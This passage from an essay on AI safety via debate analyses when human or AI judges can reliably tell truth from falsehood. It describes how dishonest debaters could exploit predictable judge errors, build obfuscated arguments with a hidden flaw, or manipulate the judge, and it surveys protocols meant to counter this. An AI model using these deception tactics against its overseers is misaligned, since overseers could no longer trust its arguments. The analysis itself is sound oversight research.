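On Alice's move before that, in a position she should win, she has one option of each kind and loses only if both fail. In a position she should lose, both her options are false claims. Two moves therefore give

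new x = 1 − (1 − x²)(1 − xy)

new y = 1 − (1 − xy)²

If the starting values are 0.9 and 0.1, the new x is 0.827, so the error rate rises from 10% to about 17%. After two more moves it is 27%. While the error rate is small, each pair of moves roughly doubles it. Halving the judge's error rate therefore allows only two more moves, and no error rate above zero is low enough if the debaters can make the debate as long as they like.

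| Moves | Alice's chance, all lines sound, judge 70% right | All lines sound, judge 60% right | One sound line, judge 90% right | One sound line, judge 99% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 74% | 59% | 83% | 98% |
| 4 | 80% | 58% | 73% | 96% |
| 6 | 86% | 55% | 62% | 93% |
| 8 | 94% | 52% | 52% | 87% |
| 10 | 98% | 46% | 42% | 78% |
| 12 | 99.9% | 39% | 30% | 68% |

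After twelve moves, Alice does better with a judge who is right 70% of the time when all her lines are sound than with one who is right 99% of the time when only one line is sound. This is because spare sound lines let her avoid the places where the judge will judge wrongly. If she has only one, she has to follow it, and Bob picks the end point.

### Game trees in which looking further ahead makes things worse

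Chess programmers encountered similar arithmetic decades ago. A program usually cannot calculate to the end of a game, so it looks some moves ahead, scores the positions there with a rough formula, and works backwards, assuming each player picks the move that scores best for them. The formula corresponds to the fallible judge. Almost everyone in the field believed that looking further ahead produced better moves.

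Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, found an infinite class of games in which searching deeper makes the choice of move more random. The simplest of them has one good and one bad option wherever the choice matters, as in the debate with one sound line. Nau tried five scoring formulas on this game, and with each of them the chance of a correct move approached 50% as the search went deeper. The good and bad options received the same score more and more often, so the program had to choose between them at random. In the debate, x and y likewise get closer until Alice's chance of winning hardly depends on whether she deserves to win.

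Nau (1982) found the same effect in a game that Pearl had invented for other purposes. The players take turns cutting a board of random ones and zeros in half, and the last square decides who wins. With fifteen moves left, a program that looked one move ahead chose correctly 58.8% of the time, one that looked ten moves ahead 53.8%, and one that looked thirteen ahead 50.1%, even though the program's scoring formula became much more accurate near the end of the game. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) reports that looking further ahead helped less when players had more options. With seven moves left and two options per move, looking five moves ahead instead of one raised the share of correct choices from 76.2% to 81.1%, but with five options it lowered the share from 59.4% to 53.8%.

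Looking further ahead does not have this effect in chess, and the likely reasons bear on debate. In Pearl's game, the values of neighbouring positions are unrelated, whereas a strong position in chess usually leads to other strong positions. When Nau rebuilt the board so that neighbouring positions resembled each other, the effect disappeared. With fourteen moves left, looking ten moves ahead instead of one raised the share of correct choices from 87.7% to 97.3%. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited* reports Pearl's finding that scattering early endings through the tree also removes the problem, and *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* adds that they have to be frequent enough. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) removed it by scoring positions on a continuous scale and modelling the errors to match.

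If a true position usually has many true and easily defended claims around it, debates should behave more like chess than like Pearl's game. Some debates also end early because one side has no reply. So errors may grow as they do in the one-line model, but this needs to be tested and shouldn't be expected in every debate.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The same formula appeared even earlier in computer engineering. In his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could work reliably if each of its parts sometimes fails. One of his designs carries each signal on a bundle of wires and repairs it when some of the wires are wrong. If a fraction α of the wires are live, two layers of gates change the fraction to about 1 − (1 − α²)². Repeating this step drives the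 fraction towards 1 if more than 61.8% of the wires start live, and towards 0 if fewer do.

Those gates are perfect, and only the incoming signal is faulty. Von Neumann also considered gates that themselves fail. Suppose each gate takes the majority of its three inputs but gives the wrong output with probability ε. If ε is below 1/6, the error can settle at a tolerable level. For example, it can settle at about 10% when each gate fails 8% of the time. If ε is 1/6 or above, the error drifts to 50% and the signal is lost. Von Neumann's rigorous construction needed a failure rate below 0.73%, but Hajek and Weller (1991) proved in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* that 1/6 is the exact limit for formulas built from three-input gates.

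Their proof that computation is possible at failure rates up to 1/6 assumes that the gates fail independently and that the designer knows the exact rate. They could show only that the limit lies between 8.4% and 1/6 if the designer knows just an upper bound on the rate.

Von Neumann could also add redundancy wherever he needed it. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, he calculated that a bundle of 1,000 wires would malfunction about 3% of the time and a bundle of 10,000 only a few times in ten billion. An honest debater can't add redundancy if only one sound argument exists. Li and colleagues' rule against fragile arguments requires such redundancy, so their protocol excludes true claims that lack it.

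### How far the comparison with debate goes

Both calculations assume that debaters know in advance where the judge will go wrong. If the judge's mistakes are instead random slips at the moment of the ruling, debaters can't steer towards them. Alice argues soundly, and the verdict is wrong only as often as the judge slips, which is 10% of the time in the example, however long the debate is. Majority votes can reduce that rate. The harm from predictable mistakes does grow with debate length, and training gives debaters a reason to learn to predict them.

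The models keep the judge's error rate at the end points fixed as a debate gets longer, but a longer debate is meant to end on claims that are easier to judge. In the one-line model, errors double with every two moves, so longer debates are still more accurate if two more moves also cut the judge's error rate by more than half. Pearl found a similar condition for a class of games. According to Nau, it requires the scoring error to fall by more than half with each additional move of search. A dispute about prime numbers gets simpler at every step until one number is left. After that, the error rate stays at the judge's rate for questions like "is 15 prime?".

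Real judges' mistakes are also systematic rather than scattered independently over the tree. A gambler who believes that a run of heads makes tails more likely will misjudge every end point that depends on that belief. Where those end points lie in the tree affects how much the error matters.

A twelve-move debate with two options per move has 4,096 end points. Alice makes six of the moves, so her choices can combine in 64 ways. Even if every line favours her, Bob wins if he can lead each combination to an end point where the judge rules wrongly. This means 64 badly placed mistakes, or 1.6% of the end points, are enough to defeat her. In a twenty-move debate the share is 0.1%. If Alice has only one sound option at each turn, a single badly placed mistake is enough at any length.

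So a judge who is right at 99.9% of the end points can get every twenty-move debate wrong, in debates of the kind where a threshold of 0.618 was supposed to be enough. *Golden games* (Larsson and Babichenko, 2019) reports a similar result for random games that sit exactly on the dividing line. In about 77% of these games, the loser could win by changing the result at one end point, and in 99.9% by changing three.

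### The human as an oracle

Irving has proposed a way to reason about such errors without knowing where they are. He treats debate as a shortcut through a very large computation that would follow every branch of an argument and put every resulting question to people. In an online comment, he split the safety of debate into two questions: whether the full computation would be safe, even with small changes to it, and whether training for debate produces something close to it. Systematic human error can make the full computation unsafe, and then good training will not help.

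*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models this by treating the human judge, H, as an oracle that answers questions. Because people vary, H gives each answer with some probability. M is a fixed procedure that decides which questions to ask H and how to combine the answers, and M(H) is the result of running M in full with H's answers. M(H) must be safe.

M can reduce random errors by asking the same question often enough, but it has to find a different question to get around a systematic error. Suppose M reviews medical trials and people reliably overlook the bias that arises when the sickest patients drop out. If M asks a thousand people whether the trial looks sound, they will all give the same wrong answer. M might do better by asking how many patients started the trial, how many finished, and why the others left.

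Irving thinks that requiring M to do this for every possible error is demanding. A more realistic starting point is a procedure N that would be safe if people made no mistakes, or only random ones, plus an assumption that limits other kinds of mistakes. His candidate assumption is that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, weighted by how often each comes up under some distribution μ. It doesn't require anyone to know which questions H gets wrong. The task is then either to build a more robust M from N or to change the rules of the debate.

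### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving's new rule lets one debater overrule some of the human answers. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob chooses a classifier, a test that marks questions as unreliable. Whenever H is asked a marked question, Bob may replace H's answer with any answer he likes. He may mark at most a fraction ε of questions, as measured by μ.

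If people are wrong on no more than ε of the questions, Bob can mark exactly those questions and correct the answers, so human error doesn't help Alice defend a false statement. But Bob can also use the rule against true statements by marking questions people answer correctly and replacing the answers with false ones. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still works whichever questions are answered wrongly, up to ε of the total.

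Suppose that in the twelve-move tree ε is 1%, μ counts every end point equally, and every line favours Alice. To win, Bob would have to overrule 64 of the 4,096 end points, or 1.6%, which exceeds the 1% limit, so Alice wins. With fourteen moves he needs 128 of 16,384, or 0.8%, and he wins. If Alice has only one sound option per turn, Bob wins at eight moves, because he needs only one end point in 256, which is less than 1%. The protocol protects the judge from false claims by rejecting many true ones, and it rejects more as arguments get longer or less redundant.

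That may be an acceptable tradeoff for safety, but it means there may be no single level of judge ability at which debate starts to work. A judge with fewer systematic errors allows a smaller ε, which lets Alice prove more, so judge strength determines how much a debate can establish.

Bob's classifier is too large to write out in a debate because it has to cover every question that might arise. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start, named Cliff, and asking him about each question as it comes up. Cliff returns to the same saved state every time, so he cannot adapt his answers to how the debate is going. The judge draws sample questions from μ to check that Cliff does not reject too many, and Alice and Bob then hold the debate knowing what he will reject. But Cliff has to plan for the entire debate before it begins. Irving considered building him up step by step but did not see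 how, because questions in different branches may overlap. It is also unclear how much of the guarantee remains when the debaters have limited computing power.

### Errors on which questions, and how many?

The guarantee depends on the distribution μ, which could be the questions people ordinarily meet (the natural distribution) or the questions trained debaters bring to the judge (the induced distribution). A judge who rarely errs on the natural distribution may still err often on the induced one. Also, if debates end up mostly in a set of questions that makes up less than ε of the natural distribution, the overruling rule lets Bob mark the whole set, and Alice can then prove hardly anything within it.

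The induced distribution avoids this mismatch, and developers can observe it by running the trained debaters. But it exists only after training, and it changes if the debaters, the rules or ε change, so an error rate measured on one generation of debaters may not apply to the next. With either distribution, somebody still has to justify the assumption that people's error rate is at most ε.

In the discussion under *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked how anyone could do that. Many important questions have no independent source of correct answers to compare the human ones with, so no experiment can measure ε directly. Dai also asked which questions have arguments robust enough to survive Bob's interference, and offered a discouraging analogy in which the human is replaced by an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will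 eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. The oracle's possible answers about that program are a tiny fraction of all its possible answers, so Bob can mark all of them, and Alice is left with only what she could have proved without the oracle.

The analogy assumes that Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the question, as he does in the version with Cliff. It is most damaging if the relevant questions are rare under μ and Alice has no other route to her conclusion. A claim supported by evidence from many unrelated fields would be harder to block. But people are most likely to want help with new and specialised questions, where the relevant human judgments may well be few and closely related.

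In reply, Irving suggested two ways to choose ε. Where more time, people or expertise lead to better answers, researchers can estimate the error rate by comparing ordinary judgments with ones made using those extra resources, but they need to know μ, which he called hard. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest ε that still allows useful progress, which could be well below the rate at which people actually err. Irving did not address the analogy with the oracle.

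Comparing the judge's answers with those of a team of experts who have plenty of time can also underestimate ε. The team will catch slips and gaps in knowledge, but if everyone on it shares a misconception with the judge, they will repeat the judge's error. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected to using a single error rate, because people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation tends to push the mistakes in a chosen direction. If debaters learn to manipulate the judge, ε will rise during training, and a value measured beforehand will be too low.

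## Which questions could keep a debate from reaching the truth?

Bob wins the debate about prime numbers because he can tell which half of the range contains Alice's false count. If he knew only that her total was wrong, he would have to guess which half to dispute, and even a judge who never makes mistakes could not help him. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that people in its experiments could deliberately put an honest opponent in this position, and called the result an obfuscated argument.

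### A flaw that neither debater can find

A debate could fail on the question of whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is prime. A computer can quickly show that it is not, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime and Bob disputes this. A number that isn't prime must have a factor above 1 and no larger than its square root, so Alice splits these possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. She chooses the dividing point so that the factor is equally likely to be on either side. Bob knows that one of her two claims is false, but he has to guess which. Alice then splits the range he picked in the same way. It takes about a thousand splits to reach a single number that the judge can test, and Bob has practically no chance of guessing right every time.

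Barnes and Christiano use a version of this example, but they doubt that it would defeat a real debate, because Bob might be able to explain to the judge why factors are so hard to find. They worry more about false arguments that look just like honest ones, and they describe how to build one. Alice picks a sub-claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say. It would probably be true if her answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the sub-claim is true and that her answer follows from it, then defends each of these steps in the same way.

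A version in formal logic shows why the flaw is so hard to find. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement, F, and picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true. She claims "A" and "if A, then F". In logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false, so exactly one of her two claims is false, and it is equally likely to be either one. She can defend each claim with a new statement of the same kind. Every round doubles the number of claims but still leaves exactly one false, so one claim in 1,024 is false after ten rounds and about one in a million after twenty.

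Bob can only say that there must be an error somewhere, and a dishonest critic could say the same about a long argument that is sound. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who vouches for it, and another who insists that it contains an error but can't say where. Checking individual steps is unlikely to help, because any step the judge picks will almost certainly be correct even if the argument is flawed. A judge who sides with the critic will punish honest debaters for making long arguments, but siding with the author will reward obfuscation.

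A stronger judge won't necessarily do better, because strength helps only with steps that come up in the debate, and here the faulty step hardly ever does. Longer debates can make the problem worse, since each time claims are split into smaller ones, a smaller share of them is false. It would help if the judge could check every step, or knew the subject well enough to say how easily an expert would notice a mistake, but such a judge would have little need for a debate.

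For questions that allow arguments of this kind, no level of judge ability is enough for debate to converge on the truth. This assumes that optimal play means the best play available to debaters with limited computing power. With unlimited power, Bob would find the factor, and the PSPACE theorem would apply again. More capable debaters would not obviously help, because the same system plays both sides and hiding a flaw in this way takes much less work than finding one.

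### The debates in which people used obfuscation

Barnes and Christiano's debates were about physics problems, and both the debaters and the judges were people. Workers from an online platform judged badly at first, apparently because of inattention or weak reasoning, so the researchers began screening them. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which selected people who could reason but would find the debate problems hard.

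Dishonest debaters also used simpler tricks than obfuscation. Some avoided precise answers, so the researchers changed the rules to require explicit claims and objections. Others made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The remedy was cross-examination, in which a copy of the debater saved from earlier in the debate is questioned. People can't be copied, so one version of the rules used a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement.

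None of these changes dealt with obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying, including problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The honest arguments were no simpler, and two of them already ran to about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. At the end points, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano thought that was probably too much to expect.

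Irving recalled these debates in an early 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. According to the transcript, he said that one winning strategy was to "veer the debate into an area where everything is confusing", and that this sometimes fooled the judge. The 2020 account describes the same tactic but gives no win rates. It adds that the tactic was less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater had many other ways to confuse people. Irving also said that nobody had foreseen the problem in theory, but Barnes and Christiano write that he and others had raised the general problem years before, and that the new finding was how often people could create it in ordinary language.

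Irving has also written that later oversight experiments were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. How often trained AI debaters would make such arguments is therefore largely unknown.

Readers of *Debate update* suggested that Bob could start a separate debate about whether Alice's argument looks suspicious. But his suspicion may come from having solved hundreds of physics problems, and he may have no argument for it that a layperson could check. Readers also suggested that both debaters write out their complete arguments in advance, so that each could search the other's for contradictions. This works if the arguments are short enough. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI's own reasoning can be short while the version that people could judge is too long even for the AI to produce. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only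 with arguments that are small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless they contain many flaws.

### Prover-estimator debate

The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. A debate goes as follows:

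1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward to the extent that his estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other. He can say, for example, that exactly one of ten is false and that it could equally well be any of them.
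4. The protocol compares what these new probabilities imply for the claim with Bob's previous estimate. Alice gains if they differ in the direction she named and loses if they differ in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate continues on it from step 2 with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a human judgment settles the remaining claim, and Alice gains if Bob's estimate was wrong in the direction she named.

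Suppose Alice has hidden one false sub-claim among ten and nobody knows which. Bob gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice has to pick one, and it will most likely be true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten again, his estimate will be off by about 1 point. Her reward depends on how far off he is, so obfuscation earns her very little.

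The same defence works for a dishonest Bob. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true and Alice needs every one of them. Bob can say that exactly one is false, give each a 90% chance of being true, and put the probability of her conclusion at zero. His estimates are consistent with each other, and Alice can't show that he is wrong by more than 10 points about any one sub-claim. This is why the protocol needs a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. For ten sub-claims that must all be true, ρ is 10, and for a hundred it is 100. For the earlier example of a claim that two thirds of published papers support, ρ is only 4, however many papers there are.

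If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every sub-claim correctly, telling the truth earns her an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does, where d is the number of levels of sub-claims. If she sometimes answers wrongly, some Bob with more computing power than Alice, but not overwhelmingly more, can limit her average reward to about that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. Her best policy is therefore to answer correctly. But with ρ = 4 and d = 5, the guaranteed reward is 1/4,096, so detecting the difference between honesty and lying in training would take many debates.

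The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing him requires the true answers, so nobody could run it on the questions for which people want debate. The bound on his computation also grows about eightfold with each additional sub-claim per level, so Alice can use only a few at a time. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a lie on some of them. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Irving mentioned the flaw in the interview and called obfuscated arguments "still unsolved". A corrected version followed in July 2026 and describes the protocol as mitigating that problem.

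### A simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee

The protocol from Li and colleagues described earlier covers the same class of questions. Alice loses if her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more. He has to understand the structure of the argument but doesn't need to know which sub-claim is false, or even how likely each one is to be true.

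| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next sub-claim | Alice, after seeing Bob's estimates | Bob, at random with calculated weights |
| What the guarantee covers | The average over many questions | Every single question |
| Bob's best strategy | Depends on how Alice plays | The same however Alice plays |
| What happens to true but fragile arguments | Alice loses on average | Alice loses immediately |

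In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to adapt to each new version of Alice, but here honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

The new protocol does not help with fragile arguments, in which one false step can ruin the whole. If every level consists of ten sub-claims that must all be true, Bob may have only a one in ten chance of picking a false one each time, and so a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing a lie after five levels. Mathematical proofs are fragile in this way, so *Avoiding Obfuscation* suggests requiring proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, for mathematical sub-claims, and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

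When debaters have limited computing power, then, the threshold depends on the question. Debate can work if there is a robust argument for the truth, but these two protocols reject the truth if every argument for it is fragile, even when the human judgments at the end are perfect. Both protocols assume that those judgments are correct, so we can't use them to work out how good a judge has to be.

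### Concepts the judge does not understand

Some difficulties arise even when one debater knows exactly where the flaw is. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the debate narrows to whether the "free functor" from sets to groups is unique. Both debaters agree that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who knows some basic mathematics can see that the conclusion follows from these premises, even without knowing what any of the terms mean. Alice can't then deny the premises, because she has already committed to where the first mistake is.

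Judging in this way is possible in theory, but Irving and colleagues did not know whether people are good at checking inferences about things they don't understand, or whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical. They also worried about a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. A program can judge such a debate by checking each small piece in turn, but people may make more mistakes when they can't follow the whole debate.

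Many expert concepts don't come with exact rules. An engineer may be right to be 90% confident that a bridge design will fail because it resembles many designs that failed, yet have no argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think that debate is suited to knowledge from step-by-step reasoning and probably works poorly for knowledge from patterns in large amounts of data. An unfamiliar concept therefore raises the threshold of judge ability when the judge can apply it by following rules. Without such rules, the threshold depends on whether the debaters can explain the concept in terms the judge knows, and for some questions any such explanation may be too long to use.

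### Evidence that has to be weighed together

Suppose the question is whether a new AI model is secretly working against its developers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even correct pieces of research could add up to an overconfident assessment of a model's safety. Imagine that ten studies each double the odds that the model is safe. If the odds start even and the studies are independent, the final odds are 1,024 to 1. But if all ten rely on the same untested assumption about how the model works, together they may justify odds of only 2 to 1, the same as one study. Bob gains nothing by examining a single study, since each may be correct about its own result.

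Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater should summarise all the evidence and the other should be free to challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition. In the example, Bob would have to challenge Alice's claim that the studies are independent, which is easy if he can name the assumption they share. But ten studies form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, and a group can be dependent even if every pair in it is independent. So the claim of independence may also contain a flaw that nobody can find.

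The stability condition limits the chance of a wrong conclusion however the errors in the sub-claims are correlated. But it assumes that everyone agrees on how the sub-claims combine, and here the debaters disagree about that. Judges would need to be good at reasoning about probabilities, which raises the threshold by an amount that depends on how the evidence is connected.

Astral Codex Ten's *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* (2026) discusses whether lockdowns are a good idea, a messier question from debates between people. Answering it requires estimating what a specific lockdown would do, weighing its costs against its benefits, and having some theory of what is good for people. Someone can then reply that lockdowns violate civil rights whatever their costs and benefits, so the calculation misses the point. According to the post, diagrams of separate premises badly misrepresent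 such disputes. The definition of a judge threshold doesn't apply if the debaters can't agree on what would count as a correct answer.

### Outcomes that depend on chance

A hospital has ten free beds, and each day the number of patients goes up or down by one with equal probability. The chance that it fills up in the next 30 days is about 7%. Suppose the debaters have to settle whether it will fill up by presenting one simulated month, and Alice presents a month in which the number goes up every day. Each step is plausible, with a probability of one half, but the whole month has a probability of less than one in a billion. If Bob may only challenge single steps, he has nothing to challenge, and a judge who assesses every step correctly will side with Alice.

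Irving and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2018 and left it open. Bob could point to a suspicious total, such as 30 increases in 30 days, but the researchers doubted that such evidence always exists. Alice could instead choose a month with 20 increases and 10 decreases, which would fill the hospital without looking very odd. Bob could answer with a different month in which the hospital does not fill up. This would show that one sample can't settle the question, but dishonest debaters could use the same reply against a typical sample.

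Asking for the probability that the hospital fills up, instead of the result of a single simulated month, helps. Alice then states the share of all possible months in which the hospital fills up, and divides it according to whether the first day brings an increase or a decrease. Bob disputes one of the two parts, as in the debate about prime numbers. They repeat this for each day, so after 30 days the judge has only one month to check. The debaters need to know the correct shares, which they can calculate for the hospital but probably not for a realistic simulation of an epidemic or the weather. So chance removes the threshold if the debate is about the plausibility of single steps, and asking for the probability can restore it only where the debaters can work out the probabilities.

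### A falsehood the judge already believes

Suppose the judge believes that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun, and Alice argues the same. Bob replies that Australia has summer while Europe has winter. The judge already knows this and can see that it doesn't fit the belief, so a single statement may be enough to change the judge's mind.

Bob's task is harder if the judge believes that the Earth is flat. When Bob mentions photographs from space, the judge thinks they are fake, and when he mentions ships disappearing over the horizon, the judge has another explanation. A commenter on *Debate update* argued that wrong beliefs usually come in sets like this, each protecting the others from contradiction. Bob may have to overturn several beliefs before he reaches the one in dispute, and a debate that follows a single line of argument may end before he gets there.

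A better judge would solve this problem, but not obfuscation, because here Bob knows what is wrong and can say it. A false belief that the judge holds stubbornly raises the level of ability needed, by an amount that depends on the belief, so the same person could judge debates about the seasons well and debates about the shape of the Earth very badly. Trained debaters will probably try to change the judge's bias, which, as Irving and colleagues note, helps if the bias is easier to reduce than to increase and hurts otherwise.

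### Questions that are too deep

A debate may also run out of statements before it reaches anything the judge can check. In that case, Irving and colleagues want the win to go to the debater who admits that the question can't be settled and successfully defends this admission.

The paper uses the game of Go again. The question is who will win from a certain position, and the debate is limited to 100 moves. Alice says that the game will take too long to decide. The debaters then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has proved that the question was answerable, and if he doesn't, Alice has proved her point. Alice can't succeed just by showing that long games are possible, because Bob may be able to force a short one. In the holiday debate, she could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would have to name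 an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska could offset.

The judge has to reward admissions of ignorance, but not too readily, or debaters will learn to say that nothing can be known. Developers would notice if debaters did this all the time, but they might not notice if Alice claimed ignorance about a question she could have answered and Bob couldn't prove that she could have. Obfuscated arguments make this more likely, because an honest debater who can't locate a real flaw and a dishonest one who has made up a flaw will both say that the matter is too complicated to settle.

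Depth alone doesn't change the judge threshold, because the definition doesn't limit the length of a debate. When length is limited, admitting ignorance doesn't help reach the right answer, but it can lead to no verdict instead of a wrong one.

### Would stronger debaters need stronger judges?

The judge threshold might rise as debaters improve, though all these cases assume it is fixed for a given kind of question. *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, Tyre's post summarising a conversation with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives reasons to expect a rise.

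In public discussion, simple falsehoods often beat complicated truths. Tyre's example is the argument that many people work hard for very little money, so the law should guarantee everyone a fair wage. He thinks this argument for a minimum wage fails, but that explaining why convincingly could take a slim textbook on supply and demand. Economists disagree about minimum wages, but the general point doesn't depend on this example. If the truth takes longer to explain than the falsehood, a dishonest debater has more material to attack.

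Tyre then compares debate with an efficient market. If people expect to enjoy a lollipop three times as much as they really will, competition still pushes its price down to the cost of production, but the market produces more lollipops than are good for anyone. Competition between debaters likewise supplies whatever arguments persuade the judge most. Sufficiently skilled debaters will exploit any difference between what is persuasive and what is true.

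A commenter on the post went further and predicted that as debaters become more capable, they will get better at arguing for false claims as well as true ones. On complex questions, the commenter expected that the most capable possible debater would find it about as easy to convince a person of a claim as of its opposite. If that is right, the ability a judge needs will eventually exceed that of every human, and verdicts will mostly depend on something other than the truth.

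One commenter on the post argued that long arguments deserve some suspicion. If an argument has 20 steps and each is 95% likely to be right, the whole has only a 36% chance of being sound, so a judge who prefers short arguments is often right to do so. But that preference doesn't help when the truth takes a textbook to explain. Another commenter proposed rejecting any proposal too complex to follow and asking for simpler ones until one is clear. That is sensible if a simpler proposal is good enough, but debate is meant for questions that may not have simple answers.

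The analogy with public discussion also leaves out the opponent. Popular falsehoods rarely meet an equally skilled critic who can pick their weakest point and stick to it until the matter is settled, and Tyre accepts that having such a critic might make debate better at finding the truth. Evenly matched debaters also improve together, so Bob's refutations should get better along with Alice's lies. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* states the assumption behind this hope, which is that every bad argument or rebuttal has a rebuttal that explains what is wrong with it. The post's defence is that it is unclear what it would mean for an argument to be bad in a way that nobody could describe. Obfuscated arguments show that this assumption is not quite enough, because their flaws are easy to describe but Bob can't find them.

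Persuasion alone can also raise the threshold only so far. Once debaters can predict every mistake a judge would make, further capability gives them no new mistakes to exploit. The threshold defined under optimal play is already at this limit. So the argument from persuasion doesn't show that there is no threshold, unless people facing complex questions can't tell good arguments from bad ones at all. Tyre's analogies don't establish this, and he says he had spent only a few minutes thinking about debate.

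## Do AI judges show a threshold when debaters are only prompted?

Researchers can show the same debate to AI judges of many different strengths. To detect a judge threshold, though, an experiment has to vary the judge's ability and the debate length separately. Most experiments with AI judges have used prompted debaters, which are existing models told to argue for an answer but not trained to win. These debaters haven't learned a particular judge's weaknesses, so their debates are probably easier to judge than debates between optimal debaters would be.

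### Handwritten digits

Debaters in the oldest experiment played closer to optimally than those in most later ones. In their 2018 test with handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues used search programs as debaters. Before revealing a pixel, a program tried 10,000 continuations of the game and checked how the judge would rule at the end of each.

The high scores in this experiment depend on a rule that makes the liar name a false digit at the start and stick to it. Without the rule, the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, so it can switch to a different one during the game.

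| Pixels revealed | Accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar may switch | Debate, liar must commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to one digit helps the honest program, which can then choose pixels that rule out that digit. Under this rule, the four-pixel judge gains more from debate than the six-pixel judge (37 points against 29.5). If the liar may switch digits, the four-pixel judge gains less (11.5 points against 15). So in this experiment, whether the weaker judge benefits more depends on whether the liar must commit.

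Going from four pixels to six also changes both judge strength and debate length. Training a good and a poor classifier on six pixels would have varied judge strength while keeping debate length fixed.

With random pixels, the six-pixel judge's mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the digits, but in debate most successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. The liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest program could not point to a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke. If they are right, these errors came from the rules of the game, and a better judge might have made many of them too.

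### Four judges on nine tasks

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had Gemini Pro 1.5 argue both sides of each question, with four models as judges: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The nine tasks had 128 questions each, and every question had one right and one wrong answer. In three tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

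When the article was hidden, debate made three of the judges more accurate than they were without help. Gemma 7B, the weakest, gained nothing. The results for the text tasks with nothing hidden were less favourable:

- Gemma 7B did worse with debate than when it answered alone.
- GPT-3.5 did better, with a p-value of 0.037, which is weak evidence in a study with so many comparisons.
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference.
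- Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse, although it was the best judge overall.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak a judge to learn much from the arguments, and that the results for Gemini Pro 1.5 are uninformative because it was no weaker than the debaters. On this reading, debate helps judges in a middle range of ability, who can follow the arguments but still have something to learn from them. The lower end of this range would be the ability at which debate starts to help, which is not yet a judge threshold.

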